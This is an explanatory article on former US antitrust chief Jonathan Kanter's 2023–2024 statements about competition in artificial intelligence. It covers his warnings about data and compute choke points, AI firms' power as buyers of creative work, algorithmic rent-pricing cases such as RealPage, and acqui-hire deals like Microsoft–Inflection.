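# Jonathan Kanter's public statements on artificial intelligence as head of the US Antitrust Division, 2023–2024

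## Kanter's office, the antitrust laws and his record of statements on AI

Jonathan Kanter is an American lawyer who led the Antitrust Division of the US Department of Justice from 16 November 2021 to 20 December 2024, under President Joe Biden. The Division enforces federal competition law. Kanter had been in office for a year when OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and in 2023 and 2024 he spoke about artificial intelligence in speeches, interviews and testimony. He warned that a few large firms could come to control the technology, and said that the antitrust laws, the oldest of which dates from 1890, already apply to it.

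Kanter began his career at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1998 and then spent two decades in private practice, where his clients included Microsoft and Yelp. Google, which competed with both, asked the Justice Department to keep him off its cases, but in January 2023 news outlets reported that the department had cleared him to work on them. Commentators place him in the New Brandeis movement, named after Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis. Its members think antitrust enforcement grew too lax from the 1980s on, and that concentrated economic power harms workers, small firms and democracy as well as shoppers.

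### The Antitrust Division and the FTC

The Division investigates companies and, when it believes one has broken the law, takes it to court, where a judge or jury decides the case. It shares its civil work with the FTC, an independent agency that Lina Khan chaired during Kanter's term. The two agencies divide investigations so that only one handles a given merger. Only the Division brings criminal antitrust cases. The FTC also protects consumers from fraud and can try some cases before its own administrative judges. At a House hearing in November 2023, Victoria Spartz, an Indiana Republican, called this arrangement "very strange" and asked Kanter how to redesign it. He left the matter to Congress, according to the printed record of the hearing, the House Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of the Department of Justice Antitrust Division* (2024).

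A speech by the head of the Division does not change the law or bind any company. At a conference in Chicago in April 2024, Kanter spoke of one conversation about why competition matters and what happens when the government enforces the antitrust laws too little. He separated this from the question of whether a particular firm's conduct violates a statute (full record in ProMarket's *Dinner Keynote with Jonathan Kanter and Lina Khan*, 2024). Most of what he said about AI belongs to the first conversation.

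### The laws Kanter could use

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) bans agreements between independent firms that restrain trade, and price fixing is the standard case. At the House hearing, Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican, recalled six gas station owners in a small town who met over coffee on Monday mornings to set the price at the pump, until the Division charged them with a crime. Because the law requires an agreement, section 1 ordinarily would not have applied if each owner had only watched the others' signs and matched their prices without an understanding between them. This is why software that watches and sets prices raises hard questions.

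Section 2 covers the conduct of a single firm. It bans monopolization, which requires both monopoly power and conduct that wins or keeps that power by shutting out rivals rather than by offering a better product. Size alone is not illegal. The biggest section 2 case of Kanter's term concerned Google's search engine. The Division had filed it in October 2020, before he arrived, and won it in August 2024. In *Assistant Attorney General Jonathan Kanter Delivers Farewell Address*, Kanter called it the first monopolization case the Division had litigated in more than 20 years.

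The Clayton Act (1914) lets the government sue before any harm has happened, because section 7 bans acquisitions that "may" substantially lessen competition. The government learns of most large deals through premerger review. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, companies planning an acquisition above a certain size must notify both agencies, pay a fee and wait, usually for 30 days at first, while one of the agencies reviews the deal. An agency that objects must persuade a court to block it. In *Statement of Jonathan Kanter*, his written testimony for the House hearing, Kanter (2023) reported nearly 4,700 notified deals over two fiscal years. The Division judged nearly two dozen mergers in the previous two years to be a risk to competition and challenged eight in court.

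Section 8 of the same act forbids competing corporations to share directors or officers, on the theory that a person who sits on both boards can pass secrets between the firms or coordinate their conduct. The government need not prove harm. Enforcers had mostly ignored the provision for a century, but Kanter's Division began to apply it systematically. By November 2023, by his count, fifteen directors had resigned from eleven boards.

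Most antitrust cases concern sellers who can raise prices, but some concern monopsony, a buyer's power to pay less. In 2022 the Division stopped Penguin Random House from buying Simon & Schuster, another of the five big American book publishers, by arguing that authors would earn less if fewer publishers bid for their manuscripts. That victory helps explain why Kanter later treated the pay of writers and artists whose work goes into AI models as an antitrust issue and not only a copyright one.

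People in the field call the layers of the AI industry the "AI stack". Khan said in Chicago that they run "from the chips to the cloud to the foundation model to the applications". The cloud is computing power that companies rent from large data centers, and a foundation model is a large general-purpose model that others build products on. The layers matter to antitrust because a company can supply another firm in one layer and compete with it in the next. For example, a cloud provider may rent machines to a startup whose model competes with its own. A choke point is an input that rivals need and that one or a few firms control. Enforcers also look for network effects, where a product gains value as more people use it, because these can favor the firm already ahead.

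### The statements of 2023

The main record covers eight occasions between March 2023 and December 2024. The Justice Department published some speeches as Kanter had prepared them. There are transcripts of the House hearing and the Chicago conversation, which include his answers to questions he had not chosen. The quotations from two interviews come from press reports.

The earliest of Kanter's statements dates from 11 March 2023, when he appeared at South by Southwest, a technology and arts festival in Austin, Texas. A photograph in Axios' *DOJ has eyes on AI, antitrust chief tells SXSW crowd* (2023) shows him on stage with Kevin Roose of The New York Times. Roose and Casey Newton were taping their podcast, and The New York Times released the conversation on 20 March as *Hard Fork Live! Big Tech's Arch Nemesis + Bot, or Not?* (2023). Kanter said people use the term AI "as if it's a very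 narrow category, but these are just tools", according to PYMNTS's *DOJ's Kanter Sets His Eyes On AI* (2023), a trade-press item based on Axios's report. He added that the Division had hired data scientists because it needed to understand those tools.

Sixteen days later, on 27 March, Kanter opened the Spring Enforcers Summit in Washington, a meeting of competition officials from 30 jurisdictions around the world and 21 American states. In *Opening Remarks at the Second Annual Spring Enforcers Summit*, he said that data had replaced oil as the power source of industry and that the power of gatekeepers was the most pressing competitive problem of the generation. He mentioned AI only in passing, listing "the pivot to AI" alongside changes in health care, finance and agriculture, and said he was "incredibly hopeful" about all of them, so long as enforcement stayed aggressive.

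Kanter said little about AI at the House hearing of 14 November 2023. His *Opening Statement Before the Subcommittee on the Administrative State*, which the department labels "as delivered", has one sentence on the subject. In it, he said that the Division was building "the technical and substantive infrastructure" to deal with competition questions about AI and other complex digital tools.

Only one paragraph of the thirteen-page written statement is about AI. In it, Kanter warned that AI could further concentrate markets and give more power to incumbents that already have the scale to compete. He wanted to protect competition in the core technology, in which he included hardware, interfaces and data, and in its uses, such as research, medical diagnosis and manufacturing. He cited Biden's recent executive order on AI in support. He did not name any company or announce an investigation in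 that paragraph.

Glenn Ivey, a Maryland Democrat, was the only member to ask about AI. He wanted to know how the Division was keeping up with it. Kanter answered that the Division first had to "understand how the stuff works", that AI is a name for "lots of different things", and that very large collections of data could tip a market toward one firm or keep newcomers out. Ivey then said that antitrust law has traditionally looked for people communicating with each other, but AI systems might share information without such communication. According to the House Judiciary Committee's transcript, he moved on to noncompete clauses before Kanter could respond. The other members used their time on Google, airlines, farmers, credit card fees and the Division's staffing.

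### Project Gretzky, data scientists and Buster

Kanter cited three kinds of preparation as evidence that the Division was ready. At South by Southwest he spoke of an AI initiative called Project Gretzky, named after the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, who is known for the advice to skate to where the puck is going. Bloomberg Government's *As Pricing Bots Flex New Muscle, Antitrust Watches AI* (2023) describes the project as Kanter's "AI and data team", but in his farewell address he described a broader effort, begun at the start of his tenure, to spot emerging issues of every sort, including the spread of large platforms in health care. He also said in the address that the project had examined AI before large language models and pricing algorithms became everyday topics, which would put the work before ChatGPT. The claim is plausible, but it rests on his own account.

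Kanter told the House that the Division had hired data scientists "for the first time ever" to analyze how companies use AI in the marketplace and to use AI in the Division's own investigations. The Division also renamed its Economic Analysis Group the Expert Analysis Group, because the staff now included technologists and behavioral economists. Kanter did not say in the House statement or the farewell address how many data scientists he had hired. When he took over, the Division had more than 350 fewer people than in 1979, and it grew by about 150 under him.

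Buster belongs to the second of those two jobs. It was a project to develop AI tools and other software in-house for discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over documents to the other. Antitrust cases produce enormous numbers of documents, and Kanter wanted to cut the cost of reading them. Buster could make the Division a faster litigant in any industry, but it would not specifically help the staff determine whether anyone was monopolizing AI. Kanter was modest even about the narrower goal, saying of the technology work that "we have only just started".

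### The statements of 2024

The first statement of 2024 came in the Chicago conversation, held on 18 April according to the agenda in the Stigler Center's *2024 Antitrust and Competition Conference* (2024). ProMarket, the center's publication, posted the transcript on 22 May. Guy Rolnik, a professor at the University of Chicago's business school, asked whether a court remedy might reach into the algorithms of large technology companies, and Kanter brought up AI himself. Rolnik then asked whether Meta, Google, Microsoft and Amazon were about to take over AI. Kanter repeated his point from Austin that AI is not "just this one single technology", discussed the few firms that hold the data, and called for "a significant degree of urgency and attentiveness".

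On 30 May he opened a full-day workshop on competition in AI that the Division held with Stanford University. The agenda in the Department of Justice's *Workshop on Promoting Competition in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists the president of the chipmaker AMD, investors, the general counsel of the French AI company Mistral and the chief negotiator of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Kanter's prepared text, *Remarks at the Promoting Competition in Artificial Intelligence Workshop*, is his fullest statement on the subject. In it he pointed to "structures and trends in AI that should give us pause", including the advantage of firms that already have large amounts of data and computing power, and the danger that AI companies would underpay the people whose work they use.

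The Financial Times published an interview with him in early June. The Italian business daily Il Sole 24 Ore reported from it that he would examine the sector "urgently" and was looking for "monopoly choke points" in everything from chips to engineering talent. On 27 June he gave a keynote at the National Press Club in Washington, at a conference on journalism held by the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, and The Guardian US. In its invitation, the institute promised a discussion of how to stop corporations from taking reporters' and publishers' work without paying, a theme close to the one he had raised at Stanford.

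In March 2023 Kanter was hiring people to understand a set of tools, and fifteen months later he was speaking of urgency and choke points. The shift may be smaller than this contrast suggests. He had already raised his worry about data and incumbents in his House statement of November 2023, and he naturally had more to say about AI at a workshop devoted to it than at a hearing on all of the Division's work. In *Justice Department and Stanford University to Cohost Workshop*, the Department of Justice's press release for the Stanford event, he still presented the day as a chance "to learn from stakeholders". His concern for creators does appear to be new in 2024, since he did not mention it in the AI passages of his 2023 testimony.

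Kanter gave his farewell address on 17 December 2024, three days before he handed the Division to his deputy, Doha Mekki. In the published version, again a prepared text, AI appears mostly as something the Division had studied, hired for and begun to use. The text omits the warning about a few firms controlling the technology, but in it he urged his successors to get better at scrutinizing algorithms and said that price fixing is the same offense "whether it is done by a human or a robot". He also listed the companies the Division had challenged, among them Google, Apple, Ticketmaster, Visa and RealPage, which makes software for setting rents, though none of those cases was about the market for AI models.

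## His warning about computing power, data, talent and payment for creators

Kanter never laid out his warning about AI step by step, but the parts he gave in several speeches and interviews fit together. AI needs enormous amounts of data and computing power, and a few firms that already dominate other digital markets hold much of both. Network effects could extend their dominance into AI. The firms have good reason to want this, since AI might otherwise displace the products they depend on. Competition is hard to restore once a market has a clear winner, so enforcers should act before AI has one. He also gave a warning about writers and artists, which concerns the same few firms as buyers of their work.

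### How a lead in data and computing could last

Universities and startups face the same costs in trying to match the advantage in computing power that Kanter described at Stanford. Former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice told the same workshop that no university or combination of universities could build language models on the scale that companies do, according to *Promoting Competition in AI*, the Antitrust Division's summary of the day.

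Kanter had put more weight on data a month earlier in Chicago. In ProMarket's transcript, he warns that if data sits with "a small few", that "may become the high water mark for competition". He meant that newcomers could not get a key ingredient, so the field might never again be as open as it was. Answering a question about remedies in the existing cases against large technology firms, he also said that many AI products are "built on data sets that were consolidated in the current environment". A court that orders a remedy in a search case, for example, may therefore need to consider AI as well.

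In the June Financial Times interview, as PYMNTS (2024) reported it, Kanter added cloud services, engineering talent and chips to his list of possible choke points, which already included data and computing power. He called the graphics processors that train large models a "scarce resource". Talent can be a choke point because few engineers know how to train such a model, and a rich firm can hire them away, sometimes taking most of a startup's staff at once. Reuters' *Explainer-Why the few big AI players worry US antitrust regulators* (2024) noted a related FTC concern that AI employers might stop skilled workers from leaving for rivals.

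However, an input can be scarce without any firm controlling it. In late May, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) had reported that top AI executives were short of electricity, computing power, chips, data and engineers. If chips are scarce because demand has outgrown what factories can make, the remedy is more factories. Antitrust law becomes relevant when a firm that controls the supply uses it to hold back rivals. Khan drew this distinction in Chicago, where she said that some bottlenecks arise for "more organic reasons", but Kanter's list, as reported, mixes the two kinds.

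At Stanford, he said only that network effects "may enable dominant firms to control these new markets". In *AI, Antitrust, and the Marketplace of Ideas* (2026), Maurice Stucke, a law professor at the University of Tennessee, describes one way this could happen. A model's training data stops at some date, so the model has to use a search engine to answer questions about later events. Developers call this grounding. Google receives nine times as many searches a day as its rivals combined. It uses people's clicks to improve its results, and better results attract more searches. According to a figure Stucke takes from the Google search case, Microsoft would need 17.5 years to collect the click-and-query data that Google collects in 13 months. Google's own model can use Google's search engine, but when OpenAI asked for a grounding partnership, Google declined.

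This evidence supports Kanter's claim well, but only for search. For the first stage of training, developers rely mainly on public web pages, which any firm with enough machines can copy. The judge in the search case also thought AI might weaken Google's hold on search, though Stucke doubts it. The Division's summary of the Stanford workshop lists how network effects influence new entrants as a question for further study, so Kanter's staff did not treat the matter as settled.

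Kanter said that power in the existing digital economy "may create a powerful incentive to control emerging innovations". *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, also argues that incumbents have "both the means and motivation" to stifle competition in AI. The Decoder reported that Kanter and Khan repeated the point in a joint statement, warning that large technology companies could extend their power in digital markets to AI.

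In the Financial Times interview, Kanter worried that AI is "at the high-water mark of competition, not the floor", his best-known line on the subject. He had used the same image in Chicago to describe what would happen if data stayed in few hands, but in the interview he applied it to the industry as it stood. He concluded that the government should move early, because an enforcer who acts "in real time" can "be less invasive". For instance, an agency that objects to one term in a contract today may not have to ask a judge to break up a company in ten years.

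Past experience gives this some support. Many competition officials admitted to Stucke and Ezrachi (2025), in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, that their agencies had missed or underrated the winner-take-most dynamics that produced Google, Apple, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. But an agency that acts early has less evidence and must persuade a judge about a market whose final shape nobody knows. Susan Athey, then the Division's chief economist, said policymakers knew there were trade-offs "if they act too fast or too slow", according to *All eyes on AI* (2024), an account of the workshop by SIEPR, the Stanford institute that co-hosted it.

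### Standard Oil, AT&T and Microsoft

At Stanford, Kanter also cited three past antitrust cases that he said had each opened a market to new firms and inventions. In his account, the 1911 Supreme Court case that split Standard Oil into 34 companies was followed by competing oil companies, the breakup of AT&T's Bell telephone system in the 1980s by much of the American telecom and internet industry, and the 2001 ruling that Microsoft had illegally monopolized by "the modern digital economy."

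The Microsoft case is the closest match to Kanter's fears about AI. The appeals court found that Microsoft had acted illegally against the Netscape browser and the Java programming language, which might eventually have let programs run without depending on Windows. Microsoft was thus a dominant firm fending off a young technology that did not yet compete with its main product. But the ruling came three years after the government sued, and by then Netscape had lost most of its users. The same court also threw out an order to split Microsoft in two. The delay supports Kanter's preference for acting in real time more than the outcome does.

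The Standard Oil, AT&T and Microsoft cases don't show that enforcers can recognize a monopoly before it forms, because each company had been dominant for years and the courts could examine what it had done. The cases support the view that opening a closed market can help, but they are weaker evidence for intervening before it closes. Kanter also chose successful cases. The government sued IBM in 1969 and dropped the case in 1982 without a verdict, while the computer industry changed around it. It is hard to tell how much of the later innovation came from the court cases, since the web was spreading quickly before the Microsoft ruling. AT&T is the best example of a direct effect, because the breakup required local telephone companies to connect their customers to rival long-distance carriers on equal terms. But the separation did not fully last. One of the regional companies created by the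 breakup bought AT&T in 2005, just as Exxon and Mobil, two of the 34 Standard Oil companies, had merged in 1999.

### A dominant buyer of writing and art

Kanter's warning about creators was more unusual. He told the Stanford audience that without competition AI companies could "exploit monopsony power on levels we have never seen before". In *Assistant Attorney General Jonathan Kanter Delivers Keynote*, the text of his National Press Club speech a month later, he described the danger as "a dominant buyer for all of the world's ideas". He reasoned that if AI companies pay little or nothing for the work that goes into their models, fewer people will be able to make a living from writing, reporting or composing. At Stanford, Michael Fricklas, chief legal officer of the publishing company Advance Publications, compared training models without paying creators to clear-cutting a forest for wood: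 "When the forest is gone, you're stuck."

An example with invented numbers shows why the number of buyers matters. Suppose a newspaper publisher wants to sell exclusive AI rights to its archive. The sale would cost it $1 million in lost subscriptions, so it will refuse anything less. One AI company thinks the archive is worth $10 million. If it is the only buyer, it can offer $1.5 million and wait for the publisher to accept. Now suppose three more companies value the archive at $8 million, $7 million and $5 million. If all four bid, the first company must pay just over $8 million to win. If it had bought the $8 million bidder beforehand, it would need to pay only a little over $7 million for the same archive.

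In practice, a publisher can license the same archive to all four companies. That could bring in more money in total, but the companies no longer have to outbid each other. Competition then raises the price mainly if each company fears lacking something its rivals have.

### The publishing merger and the link to free expression

The Division relied on the same reasoning when it won its 2022 case against a publishing merger. Penguin Random House, the largest American book publisher, had agreed in 2020 to buy Simon & Schuster, the third largest, for $2.175 billion. The Division sued in November 2021, the month Kanter took office. The case concerned books that publishers expect to sell very well, which the government identified as those with an advance of at least $250,000. An advance is money a publisher pays an author up front, and most authors never earn more than their advance from a book.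 According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2022), the merged company would have had 49 percent of this market, and four publishers together would have had about 91 percent.

Judge Florence Pan heard evidence of how competition between bidders affects authors' advances. In one auction, the two publishers were the only bidders and pushed an advance from $6 million to $8 million. In another, a Simon & Schuster editor wrote that with three bidders "we can be more guarded in our bidding". Nicholas Hill, the government's economist, estimated the merger's overall effect with a model that works like the archive example. Where the merging firms would have been the top two bidders, he removed the second bid and let the third set the price. The model predicted that advances would fall by about 4 percent, or $44,000, for Penguin Random House's authors and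 by 11.5 percent, or $105,000, for Simon & Schuster's. Pan considered this only a rough approximation, but it was consistent with the other evidence, and she blocked the deal.

When the publishers chose not to appeal, Kanter said in a Justice Department statement (2022) that the antitrust laws "apply to transactions that harm content creators and workers". The ruling supports him on that, but it is harder to apply to AI. In the publishing case the government had a defined market, market shares and auction records. At Stanford Kanter named no AI company, gave no market shares and did not identify a market in which any AI firm was the dominant buyer. The publishing case also concerned a merger, and the government would have to meet the harder test of section 2 against a buyer that had grown powerful on its own.

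At the Press Club he connected all this to journalism. He said that American newspapers had closed at an average rate of 2.5 a week in 2023, and that the country had lost two-thirds of its newspaper journalists since 2005. He blamed this largely on the online platforms that had come between newspapers and their readers and taken the advertising money. He feared that AI would spread the problem to every other kind of creative work. Newspapers would probably have lost some of that money anyway, since readers and classified advertising were moving online, but the platforms' strength left newspapers with little bargaining power.

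Free expression was the largest part of Kanter's argument. He believed that companies with power over what writers earn also have power over which ideas reach the public. He had taken the same view of the publishing merger, saying in the Justice Department (2022) press release on the ruling that it would have "ultimately impoverished our democracy". Pan noted that publishers help decide which ideas reach readers, but she wrote that she was examining the commercial market. The government won with evidence about advances, and a case about AI would need comparable evidence.

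### Copyright comes first

AI companies copied much of their training material without buying it, so there was no price for a dominant buyer to push down. Whether they may copy it depends on fair use, the rule in American copyright law that allows some copying without permission or payment. If training is fair use, an AI company that can already read the archive in the example owes nothing for training on it, however many rivals it has. Otherwise, companies must buy licenses, and the number of buyers matters a great deal. Kanter knew that antitrust alone could not ensure creators were paid. At Stanford he said creators' financial incentives would come from competition between models "acting in concert with the IP system".

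The courts have not settled the matter. In June 2025 two federal judges in California found fair use in lawsuits by authors against Anthropic and Meta, though one said such copying will often be illegal. Anthropic settled separate claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, and the settlement won final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). The settlement therefore paid authors for how Anthropic obtained their books, not for the training. In September 2026 a federal appeals court rejected a fair use defense from ROSS Intelligence, which had used a competitor's case summaries to train a legal search tool, but the court distinguished that tool from generative AI.

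The biggest pending case combines suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft. The companies say their models learn from the works and do not reproduce them, while the publishers say this is unlicensed copying to make competing products (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works. Kanter had said, as a federal official, that creators "must be properly compensated", but the federal government is now among those supporting fair use, according to Rijo (2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). The two sides had finished their written arguments by late November 2026, but the judge had not yet scheduled a hearing (Authors Guild, 2026, *Fair Use Goes to the Judge*).

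Two of the outside briefs disagree about whether a market for AI training rights exists, which Kanter took for granted. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which supports the authors and publishers, argues that "robust licensing markets" for AI training already exist, so free copying costs creators income. Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, replies that some licensees pay only for access to material or to avoid a lawsuit, and that licensing at the scale of the internet is impossible. If Sag is right, there is no general market for training rights that a dominant buyer could control, and Kanter's warning applies only to narrower deals, such as access to archives behind a paywall.

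Legal uncertainty has held back bargaining. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the chief negotiator of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, told the Stanford workshop that the union had won detailed rules on digital copies of actors but had made less progress on training, because companies did not want to limit themselves while the courts were deciding. Fricklas favored collective licensing, in which many publishers sell through one organization. This could offset the power of large buyers, but it also brings competing sellers together over price, which section 1 of the Sherman Act restricts. The Division's summary does not specify what safeguards such a scheme would need.

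Google's treatment of publishers is the clearest example of the problem Kanter described, because Google's market power affects payment whatever the courts decide about fair use. As Stucke explains, a publisher that wants to appear in Google's search results must also let Google use its pages in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that answer many searches directly. Leaving the search index is not a realistic option for most publishers. Penske Media, which publishes Rolling Stone, sued Google in 2025 and said the summaries had helped cut traffic to its sites by more than a third. Google replied that the summaries make people search more and give readers new ways to find content. The judge in the search case wrote that publishers were "caught between a rock and a hard place", but he did not order Google to give them another choice.

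## His claim that existing law covers AI, from pricing software to startup partnerships

Kanter wanted to address the dangers he described by enforcing existing law, which in his view covered AI without a new statute from Congress. At Stanford, he said that the principles of competition enforcement are the same for steam, transistors and machine learning. He said that a firm can monopolize a market for creative works "whether or not a large language model is involved", and that rivals who combine to set prices are acting together "whether or not an algorithm assists that collusion".

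The general claim is easy to accept because the Sherman Act bans kinds of conduct and mentions no technology. But its reach is limited by the distinction Kanter had drawn in the Chicago conversation between why competition matters and what is illegal. Three firms could come to control the market for AI models, with all the effects he feared, without any of them breaking the law. The old statutes are enough only if the government can prove what they require. In a pricing software case it must prove an agreement, and in a case about a deal with an AI startup it must usually prove an acquisition.

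### Two landlords and one pricing program

In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained what counts as an agreement under section 1. The firms must share something like a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". They seldom write this down, so a plaintiff may rely on circumstantial evidence. Similar prices alone are not enough, so courts look for "plus factors", such as a motive to conspire or conduct that would hurt a firm if it acted alone.

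An example with invented numbers shows why the second of these matters. Two landlords own similar 100-apartment buildings on the same street. At $2,000 a month, each fills 90 apartments and collects $180,000. If only one raises the rent to $2,200, some of its tenants move to the other building, and it fills only 70 apartments and collects $154,000. If both raise the rent to $2,200, tenants have fewer places to go, so each landlord fills 85 apartments and collects $187,000. The increase is profitable only if each landlord can count on the other to make it too.

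If the two landlords settle on $2,200 over the phone, they have fixed prices. If each buys a program that uses that landlord's own vacancies and publicly advertised rents, and both arrive at $2,200, they ordinarily have no agreement. The case is harder if the landlords never speak to each other but both send their private lease data to the same software company, each knows that the other does so, and both nearly always accept the rent the program recommends. Lawyers compare this to a wheel, with the software company as the hub and the landlords as spokes. To prove price fixing, a plaintiff must show that the wheel has a rim, meaning an agreement between the landlords themselves.

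The Division gave its view of such cases in three briefs between November 2023 and March 2024. It filed them in private lawsuits over rental software from RealPage and Yardi and over hotel rooms in Atlantic City, according to JD Supra's *DOJ and FTC File Statement of Interest* (2024). In the hotel case, according to a Justice Department press release, the Division and the FTC argued that plaintiffs need not identify direct communication between the hotels, particularly if they allege that the software company was acting in concert with the hotels. The agencies also argued that an agreement to use shared price recommendations can be illegal even if each hotel remains free to charge something else.

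### The suit against RealPage

In August 2024 the Division went further and, with eight states, sued RealPage. In announcing the case, the Justice Department said that competing landlords gave RealPage confidential rents and lease terms, which its software used to recommend rents to all of them. The software could accept recommendations automatically, and RealPage's advisers monitored whether landlords complied. One RealPage executive told a landlord that competitors' data might justify a $50 increase instead of a $10 one. Another landlord wrote that using other subscribers' data was "classic price fixing".

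The Division also accused RealPage of illegally maintaining a monopoly, with about 80 percent of the market for such software. More landlords brought more data, which made it harder for an honest competitor to catch up. RealPage's contracts with landlords were plainly agreements, so the Division did not have to rely entirely on proving a hidden pact among the landlords, although it would still have had to prove that the contracts harmed competition.

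In *Assistant Attorney General Jonathan Kanter Delivers Remarks on the Justice Department’s Lawsuit*, Kanter presented the RealPage case as proof that the law could keep up. He said Congress could not have imagined such software in 1890, but "a restraint of trade is still a restraint of trade". He also said that data science experts had examined RealPage's code during an investigation of nearly two years. This is the clearest example of the Division's new technical staff doing the work he had said it needed them to do.

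### What the courts and settlements decided

In his farewell address, Kanter welcomed a ruling that a federal court in Washington State had issued two weeks earlier in Duffy v. Yardi, and said the court had relied on the Division's brief. The court held that the per se rule applied to the renters' claims. Foley & Lardner's *Federal Court Applies Antitrust Standard of Per Se Illegality* explains that courts in earlier cases of this kind had used the "rule of reason", under which they examine what a program actually did to competition. Under the per se rule, renters need only prove the agreement, and the court presumes that it harmed competition.

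Yardi answered that the judge could consider only the renters' allegations at that stage, not the company's evidence, as Multifamily Dive reported. In October 2025 a California state court ruled for Yardi in a similar case without a trial, the first decision of its kind to reach that stage, according to Inside Class Actions. In that case, Yardi had produced its source code to show that the program did not share its clients' confidential data. Yardi then asked the Washington court to rule for it on the same evidence, LexBlog reported. *Renters Fight Yardi's Quick Win Bid In Antitrust Case* (Monterose, 2026) reported that the renters were urging the judge to refuse in March 2026.

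The main objection to the Division's view is that buying the same software as a rival is not an agreement with that rival. Two hotels can also buy the same accounting program or hire the same consultant without agreeing with each other on anything. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, accepted this objection in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025). Guests had sued Las Vegas hotels over Cendyn's pricing software, and the court upheld the dismissal because the hotels had bought their licenses independently.

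In July 2026 the Third Circuit let the Atlantic City case go ahead, holding that the guests had alleged enough to support a finding of conspiracy. The case, in which the Division had filed its brief in 2024, also concerned Cendyn's software. The guests alleged that the casino-hotels sent Cendyn their current, nonpublic prices and occupancy, and that Cendyn's clients charged the recommended rate 90 percent of the time. They also said that for years the casinos had priced rooms independently and cheaply, because they made their money from gambling. This history made the alleged change look more like a common plan.

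According to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), no federal appeals court had previously let a claim of algorithmic price fixing survive a motion to dismiss. The two rulings may differ more on facts than on law, since A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit permits algorithmic pricing case against Atlantic City hotels to proceed* emphasizes the alleged pooling of confidential data. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026) observe in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels* that the Supreme Court may have to settle the matter. The economics is also mixed, and the Third Circuit's opinion cites a study by Jeanine Miklós-Thal and Catherine Tucker, who found that better demand forecasts can make a firm more tempted to undercut its rivals when customers are willing to pay a lot.

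The RealPage case produced no such ruling. The company settled with the government in November 2025, eleven months after Kanter left. Under the deal, landlords could no longer use the software to track each other through confidential data (Rico, 2025, *Deal emerges from antitrust lawsuit that alleged landlords used pricing software*). The law firm Morris, Manning & Martin told landlords in *Rent Price Fixing?* (2025) that the case had been "much ado about nothing" and that they could mostly carry on as before. Willow Bridge, a property manager the Division had also accused, agreed to settle in July 2026 without admitting anything (McConnell, Pandya and colleagues, 2026, *DOJ’s Proposed Settlement with Property Manager Targets Algorithmic Pricing Coordination*).

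Kanter was right that courts would apply section 1 to pricing software, but the outcomes have depended on what each program does with its customers' data. New York banned algorithmic pricing in the rental market by statute, and RealPage asked a judge to stop the state from enforcing the ban, according to Patterson Belknap's *The Uncertain Fate of Algorithmic Pricing* (2026). Such a law can be useful even if the Sherman Act already applies, because enforcers may not have to look for a hidden agreement.

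### Microsoft, Inflection and the hiring of engineers

Kanter extended the same argument to deals between large technology companies and AI startups. In an AI partnership, the large company gives a startup money or computing power in return for equity, access or the startup's custom. In an acqui-hire, it hires the startup's key staff, often with a license to the technology, without buying the company. Kanter told the Financial Times in June 2024 that the Division "will not hesitate to act" if the form of a deal is different but the substance is the same. He said that enforcers look at the raw materials of a product, "whether that's steel or engineers", as quoted in Mintz's *FTC and DOJ Divide Responsibility over AI Antitrust Oversight* (2024).

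The best-known example was Microsoft's deal three months earlier with Inflection AI, which made a chatbot called Pi. Inflection had raised more than $1.5 billion from Microsoft, Nvidia and others, and investors valued it at over $4 billion a year after its founding, according to Fridman (2026), in *Rethinking Asset Acquisitions*. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Inflection's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman and almost all of its staff. Microsoft also agreed to pay about $650 million for the right to resell Inflection's technology, and Inflection's investors were to get their money back over time, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *US, Antitrust*.

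Companies then had to report acquisitions worth more than $119 million. Microsoft was paying over five times as much, but the reporting rules cover purchases of shares, assets or controlling interests, as WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026) explains. Hiring a startup's engineers is not such a purchase. If the license is nonexclusive, the startup keeps its technology and can license it to others, so the parties can argue that the deal transferred no assets.

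The premerger rules already contain a version of Kanter's principle. Under Rule 801.90, the agencies must ignore any device that companies use to avoid filing and look at the substance of the deal, according to HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026). It is hard to prove that avoidance was the purpose, because a company can reply that it only wanted to hire the employees. By June 2024 the FTC was investigating whether Microsoft had structured the Inflection deal to avoid review.

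A deal that escapes the filing rules can still violate section 7. *Do Reverse Acquihires Really Evade Antitrust Review?*, an article in Competition on the Merits, a newsletter critical of Khan and Kanter, calls the idea that acqui-hires escape antitrust review "hogwash", since the agencies can investigate any deal and sue after it closes. But the article concedes that the buyer can close at once, and that judges tend to want evidence of actual harm from a completed deal, while the government can rely more on predictions when it challenges a proposed merger. This gives the buyer a considerable advantage in a fast-moving startup market and supports Kanter's preference for acting early.

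To win under section 7, the government would have to show that Microsoft acquired stock or assets and that the acquisition may substantially lessen competition. One way to meet the first requirement, discussed in ProMarket, is to treat the engineers as the assets. This is close to Kanter's comparison with steel, but engineers, unlike steel, can leave and start another company, and antitrust law normally encourages firms to compete for workers. The argument is stronger when a whole team moves together and brings a license to everything it built.

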